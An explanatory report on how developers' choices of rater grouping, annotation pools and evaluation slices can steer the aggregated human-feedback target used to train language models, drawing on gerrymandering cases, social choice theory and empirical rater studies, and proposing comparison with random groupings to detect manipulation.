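# Detecting manipulated aggregation of human feedback by comparison with random neutral groupings

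## How human judgments become a training target, and where grouping enters

Developers of AI language models pay people, or ask their users, to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. They combine many thousands of these comparisons into a standard and train the model against it. A rater is a person who judges or compares model outputs (companies also say annotator or labeler). The aggregated target is the single score, reward function or ranking produced by combining many raters' judgments.

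Raters disagree, so someone has to decide how to combine their judgments. That includes decisions about grouping: which raters to count together, whom to ask about which tasks, and which subset of prompts to report a result on. These choices can change the aggregated target even when no rater changes a judgment. Similarly, politicians can change who wins seats by redrawing district boundaries, without changing any votes. Over the past decade or so, mathematicians have developed outlier analysis, which checks a map by comparing it with many maps drawn at random under the same rules. A similar comparison might reveal a biased grouping of raters.

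### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic version with three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, the developer collects human comparisons and fits a reward model to them. This is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to earn high scores from the reward model.

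To collect comparisons, a developer shows a rater a prompt with two responses. The rater marks which is better, often on a scale that also records how much better, but developers commonly keep only which response was preferred. Many developers buy this work from vendors who recruit and manage the raters. The developer and vendor agree on written instructions, and the data arrives in weekly batches. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, delivery takes about six weeks. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI-generated preferences goes into the latest models. Outsiders would therefore have little information for checking how a company grouped its raters.

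Some of the combining happens before anyone fits a reward model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest open collections of human judgments, released by the chip company NVIDIA, with 40,476 compared pairs and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most closely, dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. Suppose five raters give a pair +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3. The final label is +2, and the two raters who preferred the first response have no effect on it.

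The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To fit the reward model, the developer searches for the parameters that make the following quantity as small as possible when summed over all recorded comparisons:

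log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

This term is small when the response the rater chose already has the higher score (0.13 for a lead of 2) and large when it has the lower score (2.13 for a deficit of 2).

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and the reward model can score the two responses freely, the best fit puts A ahead by log(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all 100 raters lean mildly towards A or 70 firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. For this reason, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when raters really hold different views, fitting a reward model is a form of preference aggregation as well as statistical estimation, and it makes tradeoffs between people implicitly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states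 that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", and that the resulting score depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function.

In the last step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. In the idealized solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × r), where r is the response's score and β sets how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If response A scores 0.4 higher than response B, training multiplies the odds of the model producing A over B by about 1.5 when β is 1, and by about 55 when β is 10. A slight tilt in the aggregated target may therefore become a large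 one in the model's behavior. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, direct preference optimization. These developers still have to decide whose comparisons to use and how to combine them.

### Where someone chooses a grouping

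A developer makes choices about grouping at three points in this process: when it sorts raters into groups and combines the groups' results, when it draws annotation pools, and when it reports on evaluation slices.

Sorting raters is so far mostly a research proposal, meant to protect minorities whose views would be lost in a single pooled score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the common form, in which a developer clusters raters by demographics or inferred preferences and fits a separate reward function to each cluster. Very fine clusters leave too little data, while coarse ones can hide differences within a group, so there is rarely one obvious way to group raters. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, test a system in which each group, for instance a country, returns its own reward for every response. A central server then merges the rewards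 by taking an equal average, by taking the lowest, or by giving more weight to groups that the model has served badly. An equal average gives every group the same weight whatever its size, so splitting one of many groups in two nearly doubles the combined weight of its members. Other ways of combining judgments are immune to such moves. Srewa and colleagues used small models, of at most 3 billion parameters, and predictors built from opinion surveys in place of live raters.

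Annotation pools, the sets of raters who supply the judgments on a given task, are already routine. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the vendor Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding tasks, and another vendor, Translated, supplied those for multilingual tasks. Scale AI's science raters needed a relevant degree, and its coding raters needed work experience in software engineering. Scores from the Scale AI pools bunch around −2 and +2, a clear preference one way or the other, while the multilingual scores peak at a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that one vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, but they also allow that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. These data cannot separate the two explanations because vendor and task changed together. The choice of pool can still matter for training, and the Stanford textbook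 chapter *Aggregation* warns that a response's effective score depends on which raters compare which pairs.

An evaluation slice is a subset of prompts, votes or tasks on which a developer reports a model's result. For example, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier top model that reached 70.1% accuracy overall on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and 56.1% on its hard subset. Both numbers are correct, but a reader's impression of the model would depend on which one they saw. Slicing usually groups test items rather than raters, and it affects training indirectly, by influencing which model a developer keeps.

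A partition divides all the raters (or all the items) into groups that do not overlap. Switching to another partition leaves every judgment in place, but changing the pool of raters replaces some judgments with others. For example, if one community of raters prefers A to B 90% of the time and another does so 30% of the time, a pool drawn equally from both prefers A 60% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by 0.41. Changing the pool so that three quarters of it comes from the second community lowers the figure to 45% and puts B ahead by 0.20.

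To check for manipulation, a researcher who holds the judgments can recompute the result under any other partition, much as an election analyst can recount the same votes under another map. A different annotation pool would have produced judgments that nobody collected, unless many raters happened to judge the same items, so the electoral comparison fits the sorting of raters best and annotation pools less well.

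### Gerrymandering and the Ohio map of 2021

Court News Ohio's *Congressional Map Ruled Unconstitutional* defines gerrymandering as dividing an area into electoral districts to give one party an unfair advantage by diluting the opposition's voting strength. Map drawers have two basic techniques. Packing concentrates the other party's supporters in a few districts, which that party wins by far more than it needs. Cracking spreads supporters across several districts so that they are too few to win any of them.

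Suppose nine voters live in three districts of three, and five support party X while four support party Y. If a map drawer packs three X voters into one district and puts one in each of the others, Y wins two of the three districts with a minority of the votes. If the map drawer instead splits the X voters two, two and one, X wins two districts.

Ohio had 15 congressional seats to fill after the 2020 census, and its statewide vote was about 54% Republican and 46% Democratic. *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (Clark, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compares two plans from 2021 using the same votes. One has thirteen Republican-leaning districts and two Democratic-leaning ones. The other, from the Ohio Citizens' Redistricting Commission, has eight and seven. Clark and colleagues credit the 13–2 plan to the official Ohio Redistricting Commission, but according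 to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Adams v. DeWine* (2022), that commission missed its deadline without adopting a plan, and the state legislature then passed the map that became law.

The court struck down the legislature's map in January 2022 by four votes to three. The majority found that the map unduly favored the Republican Party, giving it an advantage in all but two districts. They also found that the map split Hamilton, Cuyahoga and Summit counties to combine urban voters with rural ones, which is cracking. It is harder to say whether the two Democratic districts were packed because, according to the dissenting justices, everyone agreed that Ohio's demographics and the neutral rules would produce two decidedly Democratic urban districts anyway.

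The dissenters also objected that the Ohio constitution sets no baseline for "unduly", and that the majority had in effect compared the map with proportional representation, which Ohio law does not require. This is a fair objection to using the 8–7 plan as a yardstick, since Clark and colleagues describe that plan as drawn with proportionality in mind (54% of 15 seats is about eight). To tell whether the map drawer caused a lopsided result, one needs an estimate of what maps drawn under the same rules, but without regard to party, would tend to produce.

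The number of competitive districts also depended on which past elections were used. The map's sponsors said it had seven competitive districts, where they expected the Republican candidate to get between 46% and 54% of the vote, based on six statewide federal elections from 2012 to 2020. With federal and state elections from 2016 to 2020, the same software found five in the same map.

### Gerrymandering as a manipulation of AI design

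*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) extends the idea to AI systems meant to follow the combined values of a society. The designer must decide who counts as a member of society (standing), how to find out what each member values (measurement) and how to combine the answers (aggregation). Baum defines manipulation as any action that shifts the combined values in the direction the actor wants, and he separates manipulations of a system's design from those that happen once the system is in use. A designer can manipulate standing by giving it only to allies, and measurement by asking loaded questions. Baum's example for aggregation is gerrymandering, in which the designer combines people's values in a way that amplifies those who hold certain views.

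In these terms, sorting raters into groups is part of aggregation, and selecting an annotation pool is mainly a matter of standing. NVIDIA's filter falls between the two because it is a rule for combining scores that excludes some raters. Evaluation slices don't fit clearly into the scheme, though merging the results of several slices into one ranking resembles aggregation.

Baum argues from political history and by analogy, and does not document a developer who gerrymandered its raters. He does explain why this would be hard to spot. There are usually several defensible ways to settle standing, measurement and aggregation, so a designer can work out which is most likely to produce the outcome they want and choose it. Someone who inspected only the chosen option might find nothing wrong with it.

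This leaves two questions. How far can the choice of grouping steer the aggregated target while the judgments stay the same? And can a comparison with many random groupings, drawn under the same rules, show that someone has steered it? Expert witnesses have used this kind of comparison to challenge electoral maps in court, and researchers have shuffled raters at random for other purposes, but no published study appears to have run the whole test on a preference-training pipeline.

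## Which ways of combining judgments change when raters are regrouped

How much a developer can steer a result by regrouping raters depends on what each group passes on to the next step. Regrouping does not change the result if groups pass on their total scores and head counts. If they pass on only a winner, a ranking, or an average without a head count, regrouping can change the result a great deal, and slightly more than a quarter of the raters can outvote the rest.

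### Means that no grouping can move

Suppose n raters each give a response a score. The pooled mean is the sum of the scores divided by n. Now suppose a developer sorts the raters into groups, takes the mean of each group, and averages those means with weights proportional to group size. A group with n_g raters and a total score of S_g contributes

(n_g / n) × (S_g / n_g) = S_g / n

The average of the group means, weighted by group size, equals the pooled mean under every partition, because each group's mean times its size is the sum of its scores. For example, six raters who give scores of 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1 have a mean of 3. If the two highest scorers form one group and the other four form another, the group means are 5 and 2, and the weighted average is (2 × 5 + 4 × 2) / 6 = 3. A rule is partition-invariant if its result does not depend on how the raters are grouped.

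Economists have studied this property as a defense against gerrymandering. Chambers (2005), in *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, calls it representative consistency. His test applies a rule to each district, replaces every voter's vote with the district's result, and applies the rule again to everyone. A rule passes if the final result always equals the result of applying it once to the original votes. The ordinary mean passes, and so does every quasi-arithmetic mean, which transforms the scores with an increasing function, averages them, and reverses the transformation. The geometric mean, for example, uses the logarithm.

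Chambers also proves that some of these means can come arbitrarily close to majority rule. Suppose 9 of 25 raters support a response, and the transformation is such that a share p of supporters gives the result p¹⁰ / (p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰). The pooled result is 0.3%, nearly a total defeat. If three groups of five contain three supporters each, each of those groups gives 98.3%, nearly a total victory, and the other two give 0%. Combining the five results with the same mean gives 0.3% again, because the small difference between 98.3% and 100% preserves the information about how narrow the three victories were. If a developer rounded 98.3% up to 100%, that information would be lost and the response would win.

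This works for decisions between two options. With more than two, Chambers finds that the proportional method, which takes the ordinary mean, is essentially the only natural one left.

Averaging scores makes sense only if one rater's +2 means about the same as another's. That is doubtful when one vendor's raters give stronger verdicts than another's, as in NVIDIA's data. So a mean can be unfair or inaccurate even if regrouping the raters doesn't change it.

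### What a winner or a ranking leaves out

In many procedures, each group passes on less than its total. *Consistent representative democracy* (Chambers) covers the case where voters choose from a finite list of options and each district passes on a single choice. It shows that any rule that treats all voters alike, follows them when they are unanimous, and is immune to regrouping must be a "partial priority rule", under which a voter can veto certain options by voting for one that ranks above them in a fixed order. A safety panel in which any member can block a response works this way. Regrouping its members cannot change the result, but a single member can overrule all the others.

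Passing on a full ranking does not solve the problem. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) shows that, with four or more options, no rule for combining rankings that works for every finite population size can be immune to regrouping and also meet three ordinary requirements. The rule must rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, treat all individuals alike, and treat all options alike.

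The Borda count, which gives an option points according to its place in each ranking, can produce a different result when raters are regrouped. In Mori's example, one rater prefers x and another prefers y, each indifferent among the remaining options, while a third is indifferent among all the options. If there are three options, and each rater gives an option one point for every option it equals or beats, including itself, x and y tie at 8 points each. If the rater who prefers x is grouped with the indifferent one, the group ranks x first and both members count as preferring x, so x beats y by 8 points to 7. The result changes because the group's ranking does not show that half its members had no preference.

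Mori proves a similar impossibility result for preferences that carry some information about strength but have no common unit between people. The impossibility here requires only three options. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up, is one rule that fails. A developer who rescales each group's rewards to a common range before merging them creates the same weakness, because a group with weak preferences then has as much influence per member as a group with strong ones.

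### Reinforcement

An older, weaker requirement comes from a 1973 paper by Smith, who called it separability. If A comes out ahead of B in each of two separate electorates under the same voting procedure, A should also come out ahead when their votes are counted together. H. Peyton Young used a version for choosing winners, now usually called reinforcement or consistency. If two separate electorates have some winning options in common, exactly those options should win when the electorates combine.

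These axioms characterize the scoring rules, which give each place in a rater's ranking a fixed number of points and choose the option with the most points. Smith proved that every separable procedure that treats options symmetrically is a scoring rule, provided that infinitesimal points are allowed solely to break ties. He removed the need for infinitesimal points by also requiring that a large enough group of voters can always outweigh a group of fixed size. In 1975 Young proved a matching result for choosing winners, showing that the scoring rules are exactly the rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, satisfy reinforcement and meet a similar continuity condition.

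Points add up across groups as scores do in a mean, so a developer who collects every group's point totals gets the same result however the raters are grouped. If the groups send only their rankings, reinforcement still gives some protection, because the pooled count ranks A above B whenever every group does. A manipulator who wants B to beat the pooled favorite therefore has to leave at least one group in which B is not ahead of that favorite. But reinforcement gives no protection once the groups disagree, so the Borda count fails Mori's test even though it satisfies reinforcement.

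### Majority of group majorities

The simplest rule that grouping can move is a vote of groups. Each group backs whichever response most of its members prefer, and the response with the most groups wins. Suppose there are k groups of m raters, with k and m both odd. To win, a response needs (k + 1)/2 groups, and in each of these it needs (m + 1)/2 supporters. The smallest number of supporters that can win is therefore

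(k + 1)/2 × (m + 1)/2

This is ¼ × (1 + 1/k) × (1 + 1/m) of all km raters, a share that approaches a quarter as the groups become larger and more numerous.

When 25 raters are split into five groups of five, a response can win with nine supporters if three groups contain three each, so 36% of the raters defeat the other 64%. If the same nine supporters are spread two, two, two, two and one, they win no group. A response always loses with eight supporters or fewer and always wins with 17 or more. With nine to 16 supporters, whoever draws the groups can choose the winner.

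| Supporters in the five groups | Total supporters | Groups won | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 9 of 25 | 3 | wins |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 9 of 25 | 0 | loses |
| 5, 5, 2, 2, 2 | 16 of 25 | 2 | loses |

Benadè, Ho-Nguyen and Hooker (2021), in *Political Districting without Geography*, prove the same bound for elections with equal districts and no rules about shape. In their model, a party with 41% of the vote can win 8 of 10 seats. By their formula, a party with 26% of the vote can win 51 of 100 seats. Geography often makes the possible advantage much smaller in real elections. Benadè and colleagues note that roughly 30% of Massachusetts voters are Republican, but they are spread so evenly that no legal map contains a Republican district. Raters have no such geography, so a developer can reach any result within the bound unless its own rules restrict which raters can be grouped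 together.

The bound also requires equally sized groups. Bachrach, Lev and colleagues point out in *Misrepresentation in District Voting* that without this condition the distortion has no limit. If three of 25 raters each form a group of one, and the other 22 form two groups of 11, those three control three of the five groups and can outvote everyone else.

A response can also win with less support when more responses compete. If there are m responses and the one that wins the most groups is the overall winner, a response can win with slightly more than 1/m of the first choices in slightly more than 1/m of the groups. Its share of all first choices is then just above 1/m², or about 1% with ten responses. Bachrach and colleagues measure this effect by dividing the support for the most popular response by the support for the winner. In the worst case, this ratio grows in proportion to m².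 If the winner must win more than half of the groups, the ratio grows only in proportion to m.

Extra layers lower the threshold further, and with three layers of majority voting it tends to an eighth. Bachrach and colleagues note that the problem can arise in any system with several levels of decision, such as a self-driving car whose families of sensors each vote before the car acts.

A median behaves like a majority vote, because it lies above a given value only when most ratings do. If a developer splits 25 raters into five groups of five and takes the median of the group medians, the result can be as high as the ninth-highest rating or as low as the ninth-lowest, depending on the grouping. The median of all 25 ratings is always the thirteenth-highest.

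Some rules are compromises between a vote of groups and a pooled share. *Representation in District-Based Elections* (Aybas, Celebi and Dutt, 2026) studies a family of two-party seat rules that ranges from first-past-the-post, where each district elects its local winner, to proportional representation. Only the proportional rule is fully immune to gerrymandering. But the more weight a rule gives to the statewide vote, the fewer maps would give an already overrepresented party a further gain of a given size. By analogy, a developer who mixed group verdicts with the pooled result would reduce the opportunities to steer the outcome by regrouping raters, but would not eliminate them.

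### Equal weights for unequal groups

Averaging group means preserves each group's margin, which counting group victories discards. Regrouping the raters can still change the average unless larger groups get proportionally more weight or all the groups are the same size.

Suppose 30 of 100 raters support a response. A developer puts 10 of the supporters in one group and the other 90 raters, including the remaining 20 supporters, in a second. Support is 100% in the small group and 22% in the large one. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 61%, about double the 30% support among all raters. If 10 opponents form the small group instead, the average falls to 17%. In both cases, each member of the small group has nine times the influence of a member of the large one.

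More small groups allow a larger shift. If three supporters each form their own group and the other 97 raters form a fourth, the average rises to 82%. There can be good reasons to weight groups equally, for instance to stop a populous country from outweighing a small one. But the developer then needs a reason for its choice of groups, because each new boundary changes how much the raters in those groups count.

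Weighting groups by size does not always help, because the result also depends on what the developer averages. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) cluster raters, but they also describe a method that estimates a reward model for each individual and then merges the models. That method needs no partition, although a single rater may supply too little data for a good estimate. A developer who uses clusters could average their reward models to get one target, but a cluster's Bradley–Terry score is not the mean of its members' scores. The fitted lead of A over B is the logarithm of a ratio of counts, as in the earlier case of 70 raters against 30, and averaging logarithms is not the same as pooling counts.

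Suppose 90 raters are split into three equal groups, and 39 of them prefer A. Pooling all their answers puts B ahead by 0.27. If each group contains 13 of A's supporters, each group's fit gives the same figure, and so does the average. But if one group contains 29 of A's supporters and the others contain five each, the first group's fit puts A ahead by 3.37, and the other two put B ahead by 1.61 each. The average then puts A ahead by 0.05, so A wins with 43% of the raters. This happens even though the groups are equal in size, because the nearly unanimous group's extreme score outweighs the combined scores of the other two, which favor B strongly but less extremely.

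### The worst-off group

Some developers may want to protect minorities by choosing the response whose lowest group score is highest. This is the max-min rule, one of the options Srewa and colleagues tested. Its result depends on whether the developer has put raters with opposed views in the same group or in different groups.

Suppose the winner is the response whose lowest group mean is highest. Half the raters give response A a score of 9 and the other half give it 2, while everyone gives response C a score of 5. If each group contains equal numbers from both halves, A's mean is 5.5 in every group and C's is 5, so A wins. If each group contains raters from only one half, A's lowest group mean is 2 and C's is still 5, so C wins.

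A response's lowest group mean can never be higher than its pooled mean, and the two are equal when all the groups have the same average. Splitting a group can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, because at least one of the parts must have a mean no higher than that of the whole group. If each rater is a separate group, the minimum is the lowest individual score. A developer can therefore use finer groups to lower the score of a divisive response they dislike, or coarse, mixed groups to protect one they like.

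The purpose of such a rule is often to separate opposed raters, since a minority mixed evenly into every group gets no protection. Sensitivity to grouping is therefore not in itself a flaw, but the rule protects only the minorities that the developer has recognized as groups.

Max-min rules have a further weakness when the scores come from comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of users' rewards, possibly with a constant added, give the same ordering of responses for every set of rewards that fits the comparison data. This rules out max-min. Comparisons reveal differences between scores but not their absolute level. In the example above, adding 10 to both scores of the less satisfied half would make them 12 for A and 15 for C without changing any predicted comparison.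 The lowest group score would then be 9 for A and 5 for C, so A would win even with the two halves in separate groups. A developer who uses max-min therefore has to fix a common zero point for all groups, and that choice can decide the outcome just as the grouping can.

### Why a pooled Bradley–Terry fit can still move

A developer can avoid groups by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons. The fit minimizes a sum with one term per comparison, so sorting finished records into groups and adding the groups' sums gives the same total. In that sense, the pooled fit is partition-invariant. It can still change if the developer changes which raters see which prompts or pairs, because that changes the records.

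For example, two communities of raters might judge three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. The first community's scores are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The second community dislikes C more strongly, and its scores are 3, 2.5 and 0. Both put A ahead of B by 0.5. The developer collects 1,000 comparisons of A with C and 1,000 of B with C, but none of A with B. Each community supplies half of the 2,000 comparisons.

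If each community supplies half of the comparisons for each pair, A beats C about 84% of the time and B beats C about 77% of the time. The pooled fit puts A ahead of B by 0.44, close to what both communities think. If the first community instead supplies 900 of the comparisons between A and C and only 100 of those between B and C, while the second community does the reverse, A's win rate against C falls to 75% and B's rises to 89%. The pooled fit then puts B ahead of A by 1.02.

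Nobody's preferences have changed, and each community still supplies the same share of the data. B comes out ahead because most of its comparisons came from raters who dislike C more. This also violates Smith's condition, because A ranks ahead of B when each community is fitted separately, but B ranks ahead when they are fitted together. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Here a developer who fitted the communities separately and averaged their scores would get the right order, so pooling is not always safer.

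The mix of responses in the data can change the fitted scores even when every pair goes to a representative sample of raters. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing too large, the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the other responses in the dataset. That average depends on the opponents, so if a developer adds near-copies of a response that A beats easily, A's average improves, and its fitted score may too. The paper also shows that adding such near-copies can substantially change the standard method's results, and it proposes giving similar responses less weight.

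Shirali and colleagues give a small example in which such a change reverses the ranking. Two equally common types of user score three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average and beats response 1 head to head, 50.2% to 49.8%. However, response 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with response 3, while response 2 wins only 52%. The fit ranks response 2 first when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks response 1 first when that share rises to 4%. This reversal remains even with an unlimited number of comparisons.

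A similar reversal occurred with answers from 5,101 participants in a Pew Research Center survey about electric cars. Estimated scores for Republican, Democratic and unaligned groups were used to calculate which survey answer would rank first under two mixes of alternatives. Moving a fifth of the probability from some alternatives to others changed the top answer. This test ran survey answers through a preference model and did not use raters' comparisons of AI responses.

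Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover each response's average reward across all raters from pooled comparisons if the records do not show who made which comparison. This holds even with two raters, two responses and unlimited data. A developer that discards rater identities therefore loses a way to correct the target afterwards and a way to check how the assignment affected it.

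### How hard it is to find a favorable grouping

A rule whose result depends on how voters are grouped might still be safe in practice if nobody could find a grouping that gives the result they want. Computer scientists have studied this possibility since 1992, when John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick asked how hard it is to control an election by changing its structure. One of their cases is control by partition of voters, which Maushagen and Rothe describe in *Complexity of Control by Partition of Voters and of Voter Groups* as a model of maliciously resized election districts. An organizer who knows every voter's preferences divides the voters into two groups, each group holds an election, and the winners meet in a final in which everyone votes. The question is whether some division makes a chosen candidate the only winner.

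*Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, a, c, and the fifth puts c first. If the fifth voter forms one group and the other four form another, c wins the first group while a and b tie in the second. Under a rule that eliminates tied candidates, c is the only candidate in the final and wins, although four of the five voters ranked c last.

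For plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, a fast algorithm finds a successful division whenever one exists, provided that tied candidates are eliminated. If tied candidates all advance, Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Bartholdi and his co-authors had proved the same kind of hardness for Condorcet voting, where a winner must beat every other candidate head to head. Preventing a candidate from winning can be easier than making one win, and a fast algorithm exists for it under Condorcet voting.

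The original model allows voters to be split into one group of three and another of 100 million. *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) adds more realistic restrictions. Requiring two groups of equal size leaves the plurality problem easy when ties eliminate candidates. Requiring certain voters to stay together, such as everyone in one apartment building, often turns an easy problem into an NP-complete one. A developer who has to keep all raters from one country or vendor in the same group faces this kind of restriction.

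Geography also makes a winning grouping harder to find. Lewenberg, Lev and Rosenschein (2017), in *Divide and Conquer*, study an organizer who chooses where to put ballot boxes when each voter goes to the nearest one. They prove that finding a winning choice is NP-complete in the worst case. *Manipulating Districts to Win Elections* (2020) analyzes in finer detail the same problem of deciding whether some set of k boxes lets the preferred candidate win at least a given number of those boxes. Other researchers represent voters as points in a network and require each district to be connected.

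These results offer only weak protection against manipulation, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and a manipulator needs to solve only one case. Lewenberg and colleagues also wrote a greedy algorithm, which builds a solution by repeatedly taking the best immediate step, and tested it on data from the 2015 Israeli and British elections. Erdélyi and colleagues acknowledge that fast algorithms of this kind often do well on hard election problems. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the number of inputs that any fast algorithm gets wrong must grow very quickly as the problems get larger, but those inputs may still be a small share of the total.

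A winning grouping of raters may be easy to find. With two responses, equal groups and no restrictions on membership, a developer who has the judgments can build one by hand, putting bare majorities of supporters into just over half of the groups. Random trial and error also works on a small pool. There are about 5.2 trillion ways to divide 25 raters into five groups of five, and the nine supporters win in about one in 200 of them. Trying 1,000 random groupings would give a better than 99% chance of finding one. A team that tried many groupings in good faith and kept the one whose result it liked most could also end up with a winning grouping.

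Restrictions on membership reduce the number of possible groupings, sometimes enough to check every one. A developer who must keep each of 12 countries whole and combine them into three regions has 86,526 ways to do it. If the merging rule is simple, such as a vote of regions, a laptop can check them all in seconds.

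## Measured effects of rater choice on the aggregated target

Arithmetic shows how far a change of grouping could move an aggregated target, while experiments with real raters show how far targets do move. Most of these experiments change the annotation pool rather than the grouping, either by collecting feedback from one social group at a time or by removing some of the raters. A few keep the raters and change the rule for combining their judgments. One experiment changed only the grouping, but it used simulated raters.

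### Feedback from different social groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained language models on feedback from contrasting social groups and compared the results. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five AI responses to gender-related prompts, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. All the groups rated responses from the same set of 1,761, so differences between their ratings are unlikely to reflect different topics. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

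The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings per group. Models trained on women's feedback scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 4.6 points higher than models trained on Black participants'. The effects did not spread to other qualities. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not measurably change emotional awareness.

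This is direct evidence that the choice of pool can change a trained model. It is weaker evidence that one group's feedback makes a model better, because another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Its scores matched human experts' scores 85% of the time, but it may score emotional awareness more as liberal or White raters would, which would favor the models trained on their feedback.

Raters from the same group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in their scores, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the prompts explained 27%. A small group difference can still affect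 the aggregate, because individual differences tend to cancel out as a pool grows, while a tendency shared by most of its members does not.

Group differences do not appear in every task. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, chose the better action in everyday scenarios, and their choices were consistent across all recorded demographic groups. Some apparent gaps also come from unequal numbers of raters. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares AI predictions with the ratings of different groups. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each item, many of the gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed.

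### Filtering raters for quality

A developer can also change the pool by removing raters, which is routine and often necessary. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how researchers collecting the Community Alignment dataset removed more than 350 people who failed repeated quality checks, including attention tests and reviews of the reasons raters gave for their choices.

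Filtering by the ratings themselves is riskier, because an unusual rater may be careless or may simply disagree. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. One contained safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other survey answers from 207 people, 40 of them spammers. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of raters, the average label moved away from the average among genuine raters. The filters often removed genuine dissenters and missed spammers, most of whom gave answers that looked like everyone else's. The spammers who did stand out tended to repeat one answer, whereas some filters work best against random answers.

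Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered the PluriHarms raters by consistency in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They sorted the prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each rater, they compared the variation in scores within a theme with the variation across random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. Raters whose scores varied relatively little within themes counted as consistent. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 0–100 scale than the less consistent half.

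To see how this affected majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and checked whether most of them scored it as harmful, with 50 as the threshold. They did this with all the raters, with the more consistent half, and with the less consistent half. Compared with the full pool, the majority label flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) with the more consistent half and for 11 (7%) with the less consistent half. The abstract says that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of labels, but that figure appears to add the two counts.

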